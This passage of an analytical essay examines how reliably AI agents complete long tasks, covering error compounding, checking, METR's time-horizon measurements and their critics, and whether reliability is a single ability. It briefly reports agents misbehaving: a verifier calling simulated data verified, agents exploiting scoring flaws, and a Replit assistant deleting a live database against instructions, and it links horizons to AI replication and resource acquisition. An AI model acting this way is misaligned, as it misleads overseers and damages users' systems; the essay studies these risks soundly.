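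Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that errors overlap more among more capable models. If this continues, voting will remove a smaller share of errors as models improve, though there should also be fewer errors.

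### Checking and trying again

For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A perfect checker could therefore have beaten both the majority vote and the best single model by a wide margin. Checking is potentially much more powerful than voting because one correct attempt is enough, provided the agent can recognise it.

The frequency of checks matters a great deal. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and has a test that never misses an error. If it can apply the test only at the end of a 1,000-step task, it will need about 23,000 attempts on average. If it can test its work every 100 steps and return to the last good point, each stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average. The whole task takes about 2,700 steps, less than three times the minimum.

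Separate agents can also share partial results, so a later attempt doesn't have to start from the beginning. In a July 2026 security incident, many AI agents built on one another's work.

Real checks miss things. If checking catches and repairs a share r of the errors, the remaining error rate is e(1 − r). With an initial error rate of 1%, this gives the following requirements for succeeding half the time:

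| Task length | Share of errors the agent must catch and repair |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | 31% |
| 1,000 steps | 93.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 99.3% |
| 100,000 steps | 99.93% |

A 10,000-step task produces about 100 errors at this rate, and the agent has to deal with every one. It can tolerate imperfect steps only if it detects errors almost perfectly. The formula slightly overestimates the chance of success, because repairs can also fail.

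Finding errors may not be much of an obstacle when a task has an exact test that is easy to run, as many programming tasks do. For other tasks, the hard part becomes noticing errors instead of avoiding them.

### Errors that nobody notices

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a job. The runs came from two public collections, and most were attempts to answer research questions. An AI, Anthropic's Claude, read each run in full and annotated it following a written protocol. The study has no measure of Claude's agreement with human annotators using the same protocol. However, 88 of the runs already had a human label for the decisive mistake, and in 59% of these Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the labelled mistake.

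Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified.

Detection alone did not help much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one, and soon returned to much the same loop.

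The study covers only failed runs. When agents notice and repair an error, the run will often succeed and so be left out of the sample, which makes the lack of successful repairs less striking than it sounds. Knowing that a run failed also makes it easier for an annotator to spot contradicting evidence. The study can't show what share of all errors agents catch, but it suggests that they often had the information to catch the ones they missed.

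*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detection more directly, using agents that operate a desktop computer. Each agent took over partway through a failed run, up to 25 steps after the mistake, without being told that anything was wrong. Across six agents, the highest detection rate was 44%, and the highest rate of completing the task in at least one of three attempts was 25.5%. If an agent with a 1% error rate caught and repaired 44% of its errors, its 50% point would rise from 69 steps to only about 123. Agents should catch a larger share of errors in ordinary work, because this test included only errors that another agent, or an earlier run of the same agent, had already missed.

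The errors were hard to catch partly because they became evident a median of 17 steps after their cause. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so the original mistake was often nearly or already out of view. A model that does tasks well can still miss its own errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of one set of tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

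Agents may have had little practice at correcting errors. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, all five models studied spent only a small part of their effort on correction. Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on about 8,600 examples of successful recovery, and the share of errors it noticed rose from 20% to 35%. It also completed more tasks from a clean start, which suggests that the training helps with ordinary work.

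Developers can also improve error detection without changing the model. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they have something external to check it against. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such a check. One agent manages the project and assigns one subtask at a time, a second carries it out, and a third audits the result by inspecting the actual files and programs, which it may not change. The auditor doesn't see the second agent's reasoning, and the manager marks work as complete only when the audit supports it.

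With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, in all three roles, the new system raised the success rate on the WeaveBench benchmark from 51.8% to 80.7%, eliminating 60% of the failures. In one task, the ordinary agent returned to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. The new system recorded what was still missing, and later agents obtained most of it another way. Since the auditor was the same model as the agent it checked, its advantage presumably came from looking at the result afresh. The comparison does not isolate the effect of auditing, because the new system also divided up the work and gave each subtask a clean context.

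The system used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it used 24% fewer and still raised success from 69.7% to 77.2%. On short analytical tasks, it helped least and sometimes made results worse. Ma and colleagues point out that an audit can detect a wrong result but cannot supply an ability the model lacks.

### Actions that cannot be undone

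An agent may notice an error too late to fix it. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a test of long and repetitive computer work, agents did better on web tasks, where most actions are reversible, than on spreadsheets and documents, where one misplaced paste can ruin a file beyond recovery. If one error in 20 is irreversible, an agent with a 1% error rate that repairs all its other errors still makes an irreversible error on 0.05% of steps. It has a 50% chance of completing about 1,400 steps without one, and better checking after the fact cannot raise that number.

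The usual safeguard is to save the agent's state regularly and restore an earlier version when something goes wrong, but this doesn't undo effects outside the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent would have let it try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

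Restoring an agent to an earlier point can make matters worse. If that point is before a payment, the agent may pay a second time. Conventional software avoids this by attaching a label to each request so that the recipient can discard duplicates, but an agent writes its request anew, and the new version may not match the old label. It is hard to tell from the 95 failed runs how often such problems spoil real projects, because in 92 of those runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

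Voting has an advantage over auditing here because agents can vote before any of them acts. It seems sensible to require more than a bare majority for an irreversible action. Li and Hai found that setting the required number of approvals according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, and the measured overlap between voters, reduced losses by about 16% compared with majority rule. However, stricter rules block more good actions, and they protect less well when errors overlap, because copies that all share a misconception may unanimously approve a disastrous action.

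## How long are the tasks that AI agents complete, and how fast is the length growing?

METR scores only the final result of a task, so an agent that makes ten mistakes and repairs them all passes, as does an agent that makes none. A time horizon therefore reflects both how well an agent avoids errors and how well it repairs them, and can't separate the two. It is still the most widely used measure of how much work an agent can do before a failure it can't recover from.

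### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a revised version of METR's first paper on the subject, describes the original set of 170. It had 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours from a collection called HCAST, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One of the easiest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. A much harder task, which takes eight hours, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips.

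METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. On the tasks of a minute or more, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

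Next, an agent attempts each task several times, eight in the original study and six now. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, the agent must reach a threshold based on human performance to pass. METR also looks for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change the result.

The last step is to fit METR's logistic curve, in which β sets how steeply success falls with length, to each agent's results. The curve crosses 50% at the horizon h, and for any other success rate p the horizon is

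t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a flatter curve makes it a smaller fraction.

According to METR, agents finish these tasks much faster than people largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and need to look up less information. This matters when calculating how errors compound, because a task that takes a person an hour may give an agent fewer chances to make a mistake than it gives the person.

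### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds. By early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour, and OpenAI's o3 soon reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). They trust this rate more than any single horizon. If METR had chosen tasks that are easy for AI, every model's measured horizon would be longer, but the growth rate would change much less.

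Better error correction seems to have contributed to the growth in task length. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that wasn't working, while o1 did so only twice. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not strictly comparable, because o1 could do more of the tasks and so failed at harder ones.

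In January 2026 METR published a revision with 228 tasks, which increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table compares the estimates for four models, with 95% ranges in brackets. METR's original 80% horizons for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Ord's paper, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder.

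| Model | Original 50% horizon | Original 80% horizon | Revised 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 15 min | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 20 min | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 25 min | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 27 min | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

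The often-quoted horizon of a little over two hours for GPT-5 is the original estimate, which the revision raised by 55%. The ranges are still wide, partly because METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

The revision also made recent progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones, with a range of 107 to 161. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR had not retested the oldest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with about seventeenfold for one that doubles every 89 days.

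Longer tasks would narrow the ranges, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The models soon exceeded what the revised set could reliably measure, too. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, along with a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

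In November 2026, METR published results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in a year. This is about twice as fast as the seven-month trend but slower than the 89-day doubling time that METR had estimated in January for models since 2024, so progress may not have sped up again during 2026. The 27 hours are not directly comparable with the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 on the earlier tasks.

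If the new rate continued, the length of tasks that agents complete would grow from 27 hours to a working month (167 hours) in about nine and a half months, around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the older trend and estimated that agents would reach 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes turned out to be hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By the revised estimates, the best models crossed this easier range between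 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour. This probably accounts for some of the fast growth measured since 2023, but the growth from one hour to 27 hours was entirely above that range.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on three of four measures, including METR's 50% horizon. The three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work without such checks.

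### Higher success rates

Over the years to 2025, the 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days. But between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, the 50% horizon tripled on the original tasks while the 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 27. The 80% horizon then rose to about 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect METR's change of tasks.

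METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require a much larger set of tasks with almost no faults, including very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. If a bug makes one task in 100 impossible, a perfect agent scores 99%, and METR could not distinguish it from an agent that fails one in 100 sound tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. The months in which the 80% horizon hardly changed are a reason for caution about this, at least over short periods.

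The existing curves can give only a rough estimate of the 99% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, the typical ratio in METR's first study, METR's logistic curve puts its 99% horizon at about eight minutes. Hamilton's falling-hazard curve would generally give an even shorter one.

This gap matters a great deal for any claim about error-free operation. If a project has ten four-hour parts and failure at any part is final, an agent that succeeds at each part 80% of the time has an 11% chance of finishing, while one that succeeds 99% of the time has a 90% chance. METR's published horizons cannot show which kind of agent exists at four hours. METR also acknowledges that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake, so an agent could have a long horizon because it is good at trying again, and still be unfit for a project that one serious error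 would end.

### Are the human times right?

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the human completion times used to calculate it, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these times are bad enough to make the results almost meaningless. The 140 people who supplied times for HCAST came mainly from the professional networks of METR's employees. METR's 2025 study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, about three per task. Witkin considers the group too small and unrepresentative to stand for software engineers in general.

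He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, at $50 to $100, so that slow workers earned more. If people dawdled, the tasks would look longer than they are, and so would the horizons of the agents that complete them. But METR also offered bonuses for success and speed. The fastest person on a task received an extra payment equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. On a task that took four hours on average, someone with a real chance of being fastest could lose a bonus worth four hours' pay by working slowly, whereas someone with no chance could earn an extra hour's pay by working an hour longer. It is hard to say which incentive was stronger.

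However, a uniform error in the human times would not affect the growth rate. If every task really takes c times less than METR recorded, then every agent's horizon is also c times too long. On a logarithmic scale,

log(measured horizon) = log(true horizon) + log c

If every task length is overestimated by the same factor c, the trend line on a log scale moves up by log c, but its slope and the doubling time stay the same. Only an error that changes with the length of the task could make growth look faster or slower than it is.

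The best answer to Witkin so far is ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats each human time as exact, so ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. This correction goes against Witkin's suspicion that the horizons are too long.

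ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to easy ones, and the true horizons would have grown faster than METR reported. The opposite error, such as people dawdling more on long tasks, would mean the true growth was slower. After the reanalysis, Witkin's objections count much less against the trend than against the individual horizons, but the reanalysis does not show how people behaved on tasks that METR never timed.

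Witkin's other complaint about HCAST is that models may have seen the answers in training. METR acknowledges that about a third of its tasks have public solutions. Among the 35 families of related tasks that Witkin could identify in the 2025 study, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public task descriptions. Newer models might have learned more of these, which would make growth look too fast. METR ran a small check for this by asking agents to make some fixes to its own software that had not been published. The agents did about as well as expected from the time contractors took.

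*The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), published in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, raises a more basic objection. It praises the tasks but calls it a flawed premise to measure a problem's difficulty by the time an expert needs. One task, a program to process payments and detect duplicates, took people an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, but it might be easy or hard for an AI for reasons unrelated to that time. In METR's 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success rates, so time was a good predictor overall. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks of similar length suggest that it is much less useful for predicting success on a single task. Fithian's flat stretch also shows that a fifteenfold difference in human time can make almost no difference to an AI's performance.

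### Agents at work inside AI companies

The tasks that AI researchers give agents in their daily work test whether METR's horizons apply outside its benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a summary in Ukrainian, reports that over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, so people supplied some of the correction or guidance that an agent working alone would lack.

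OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, gives success rates for agents working without help. Task lengths are estimates of the hours a person would need.

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest, and they vary greatly with the kind of work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI also warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those, the success rate rises even when the agents stay the same. Success is also difficult to judge because, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*,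 work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, a figure already adjusted upward for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. For Google, he derives about nine minutes from a similar chart that the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend. He estimates that benchmark horizons at the same success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

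The two ratios depend partly on how Naam estimated the benchmark horizons. They imply about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's, which he inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many tests. Using the four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview instead would make the gaps 15-fold and 27-fold. Four hours is probably too low, though, because the agents at work in October were newer than Mythos Preview.

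Much of the remaining difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, because someone who already knows the project would be much faster. When METR timed people on fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI and Google base their estimates on a researcher who knows the project, this difference in speed alone would reduce gaps of 33 and 41 times to roughly two to eight times.

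METR's tasks are also clean, with precise instructions, automatic scoring and nobody else changing the files while the agent works. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been METR's main result. METR later found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. OpenAI's standard is stricter in another way, since a task no longer counts as unaided once a person steps in, even if the agent would have finished it alone.

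Unfamiliar projects and clean tasks can explain why horizons are shorter on real work, but not why they should grow more slowly. If both factors stayed constant, they would shift the line without changing its slope, as a uniform error in the human times would. In the 2025 study, agents improved at about the same rate on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, which suggests that the slope is similar. Naam's claim about growth therefore challenges METR's chart more seriously than his ratios do.

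OpenAI's figures support him more at the 80% success level than at 50%. If its two groups of tasks take three and six hours on average, a logistic curve through the success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October, a much smaller improvement. The 80% estimates are shaky because they extend each curve to tasks far shorter than those it was fitted to. If the pattern is real, agents at OpenAI have become much better at sometimes completing hard tasks and only a little better at reliably completing easier ones.

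How much this gap matters depends on which horizon a project needs. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's current pace, horizons on real work would reach today's benchmark levels in about 18 months. At the slower pace these rough figures suggest for the 80% horizon, that would take nearly eight years.

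## Is long-horizon reliability a single ability, and is it the one that is missing?

A horizon measured on software tasks can warn of replication, resource acquisition and self-improvement only if the ability behind it carries over to those projects. Premise 4 is that it does, because long-horizon reliability is largely one ability. Premise 5 is that this ability is the one requirement AI systems still lack when they have met all the others. Both premises are hard to assess without knowing what a horizon measures, since an agent can fail a long task without making what people would normally call a mistake.

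### Inability and bad luck

METR treats the horizon as a measure of task difficulty and warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" excludes work that people could split up, such as the thousand one-hour maths problems in METR's example.

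A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, but it is also more likely to include something the agent can't do at all. GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours suggest that both matter. If every attempt at these tasks had an even chance of success, six attempts at each would give a very different pattern from the one METR found.

| Result of six attempts | If every attempt had a 50% chance | GPT-5 |
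|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 1.6% of tasks | about a third |
| Some succeed, some fail | 97% | about a third |
| All fail | 1.6% | about a third |

Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Its overall success rate is then 50%, and the variance of a single result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4. Differences between tasks contribute 1/6 of this (⅓ × ¼ = 1/12 each from the third of tasks it always passes and the third it always fails), and chance within the mixed tasks contributes the remaining 1/12. So two-thirds of the variance comes from which task GPT-5 gets, and one-third from chance.

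Random slips could produce this pattern only if tasks that take people similar amounts of time had vastly different numbers of steps where a slip is fatal. An agent needs a 95% chance of success on each attempt to pass all six about three times in four, and a 5% chance to fail all six equally often. If the error rate per step is the same, the task with the 5% chance would need 58 times as many steps where a slip is fatal as the task with the 95% chance, even though people take about as long on both.

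The difference matters for the remedies that premise 3 rules out. An agent with a 50% chance on every task, six attempts and a perfect checker would solve 98% of the tasks. An agent with GPT-5's pattern and the same attempts and checker would solve only about 66%, because more attempts don't help with the third of tasks that it always fails.

Consistent failure doesn't prove that an agent lacks some skill. The agent may make the same wrong assumption every time, just as models voting on an answer may share a misconception, or the task itself may be faulty. A hint might then help where another attempt would not. The horizon counts all these cases as failures, along with ordinary slips, so it mixes reliability with what a model can do at all.

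### Difficulty at a given length

A reanalysis called *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates difficulty from length with a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes, but it also varies randomly, so two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. A sizeable share of METR's tasks came out as hard as tasks more than twenty times their length.

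This has a large effect on the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 48 seconds on a task drawn at random. The second figure is shorter because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. METR's own figure was 15 minutes.

A statistician who works with METR replied that his own, similar statistical model had produced 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty, since many of the tasks had never been timed with a person. The size of the effect is in dispute, but some of the difference in difficulty must be real, because GPT-5 passed one task every time and failed another of similar length every time.

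### One ability or several

Premise 4 requires what the formula assumes, that each agent has a single ability, θ, and that all other differences in performance come from the tasks. An agent may then do much worse at one kind of work than another simply because the tasks are harder. The premise is in doubt if different agents excel at different kinds of work, or if their abilities at those kinds of work grow at different rates.

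METR's comparison of fields is fairly consistent with a single ability. It found similar exponential growth in each field, but from very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or a lag of three to four years at the old doubling time of seven months and 19 to 24 months at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Even if premise 4 is true, we can't use the software horizon to predict when another capability will arrive until somebody has measured the gap between the two.

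Another possible explanation for parallel growth is that developers are improving many separate abilities at once, with more computing power, more data and training in more fields. Forecasts don't depend on which explanation is right as long as the growth stays parallel, but the keystone argument does. If the abilities are separate, an AI that gained one would not automatically gain the others, and their growth rates could diverge whenever developers concentrated on some fields. This may have already begun, since the recent acceleration that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics.

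The link between length and success is also weaker in some sets of software tasks. METR's note says OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly indicate how many hours an engineer would need, and the METR researcher who wrote the note did not know why it failed to predict success.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) addressed this question by examining why agents fail. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent that takes 50 actions and still fails to make a purchase that requires eight has failed a short task.

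They then sorted the failures into seven types:

- changes or faults in the environment that the agent doesn't notice;
- misread or unclear instructions;
- false assumptions;
- bad plans;
- early errors that spoil later work;
- information lost because the record outgrew the agent's memory;
- instructions still in the record that the agent no longer follows.

The last type is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a user tells an agent never to touch the part of a database that handles payments, and much later the agent proposes a clean-up that would alter it. In an example of early errors spreading, an agent fails to filter out deleted entries when it builds a table, which inflates the results of every later analysis that uses the table.

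As tasks got longer, failures of planning and memory became more prominent. Memory still accounted for a minority of all failures, since lost information, forgotten instructions and false assumptions together made up only 27.5%. An AI judge classified the failures. On 40 test runs, it agreed with a human annotator well above chance (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) and more closely than two human experts agreed with each other (0.61).

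These seven types of failure call for different remedies, such as a checklist of the user's restrictions or a second look at the plan, so long-horizon reliability seems to consist of several abilities. There aren't necessarily seven, because the types overlap. For example, a plan may be bad because the agent has forgotten an instruction.

The way success fell with length is better evidence against a single limit. Success held up fairly well at first and then collapsed, instead of dropping by the same proportion with each added subtask. It collapsed after very few added subtasks on websites and after more on operating systems and databases, and it was low almost from the start on simulated robot tasks. The limit in one setting was therefore a poor guide to the limit in another. However, Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened the website and robot tasks by joining independent tasks together, and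 METR would not count the result as a long task.

They also conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But they tested models from 2025, and METR's longest measured horizon has since grown from a few hours to 27 hours, so agents have clearly overcome many such failures in software, whether through stronger models or better scaffolds.

Agents' success rates can vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI reports that in its own research, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

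By comparison, success fell only from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Different kinds of task also differ in length, and launching a training run may be a bigger job than watching one. But for length alone to explain the gap between 79% success on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks, the serving-code tasks would have to be nearly 40 times as long, based on a logistic curve through the 46% and 35% figures. That seems implausible, so the kind of work probably matters too.

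### Accuracy without consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reliability does not automatically improve as models become more accurate. If they are right, premise 4 is harder to believe. They borrowed four tests from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in its surroundings, knows when it is likely to fail, and does limited harm when it does fail. On two benchmarks, across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little.

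Their kind of reliability differs from the ability to finish long tasks, because they designed their measures to be independent of success. The score for consistent outcomes is

C = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task and the average runs over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a new model starts to solve half its attempts at a task that its predecessor never solved, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, although everyone would prefer the new model. GPT-5 would score about 0.67 on the tasks near its horizon, half of it for tasks that it never solves.

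Other parts of the score are higher when an agent takes the same route and uses a similar amount of computing power each time. This consistency is useful to an auditor, but an agent can finish a long project without it, so slow progress on the overall score doesn't show that long-horizon reliability has stalled.

Robustness measures are more relevant to long tasks. They compare an agent's normal success rate with its rate when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in a different order, or the user phrases a request differently. An agent working for weeks is bound to meet many such changes. Knowing when it is likely to be wrong would also help the agent decide what to check.

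Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. One of their examples is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. One such mistake may end a project that could have recovered from many small inconsistencies.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in a way that requires correct answers. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four similar versions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the versions in a family.

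Most of that drop could come from ordinary compounding. If each answer has a 97% chance of being correct, four independent answers will all be correct about 89% of the time. The same five models got at least one right answer in every family, so they had the necessary ability but did not use it consistently. GPT-5's failures near its horizon were largely the opposite, since it failed many tasks on every attempt.

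Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the gap between being right at least once and being right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The best models had the smallest gaps, which suggests that consistency improves with general ability when the measure gives no credit for consistent failure. This must be true at the extreme, because a model that is always right is also consistent.

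Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. METR also attributes short horizons in visual computer use to poor perception, so the two results point to a specific weakness that longer practice at software tasks would not obviously fix.

The test overstates how often models slip in ordinary work, because its designers looked for simple questions that make a failure surprising. Even so, an agent that faced such a question at every step and answered with 97% accuracy would have only an even chance of completing 23 steps if every uncorrected error ended the task.

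### Judgement

Judgement means choosing well when no quick or clear test shows whether the choice was right. METR's main tests measure little of it, by design. METR acknowledges, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for sensible value judgements. An agent could therefore have a very long horizon on these tasks and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing.

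The November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues tried to fill this gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

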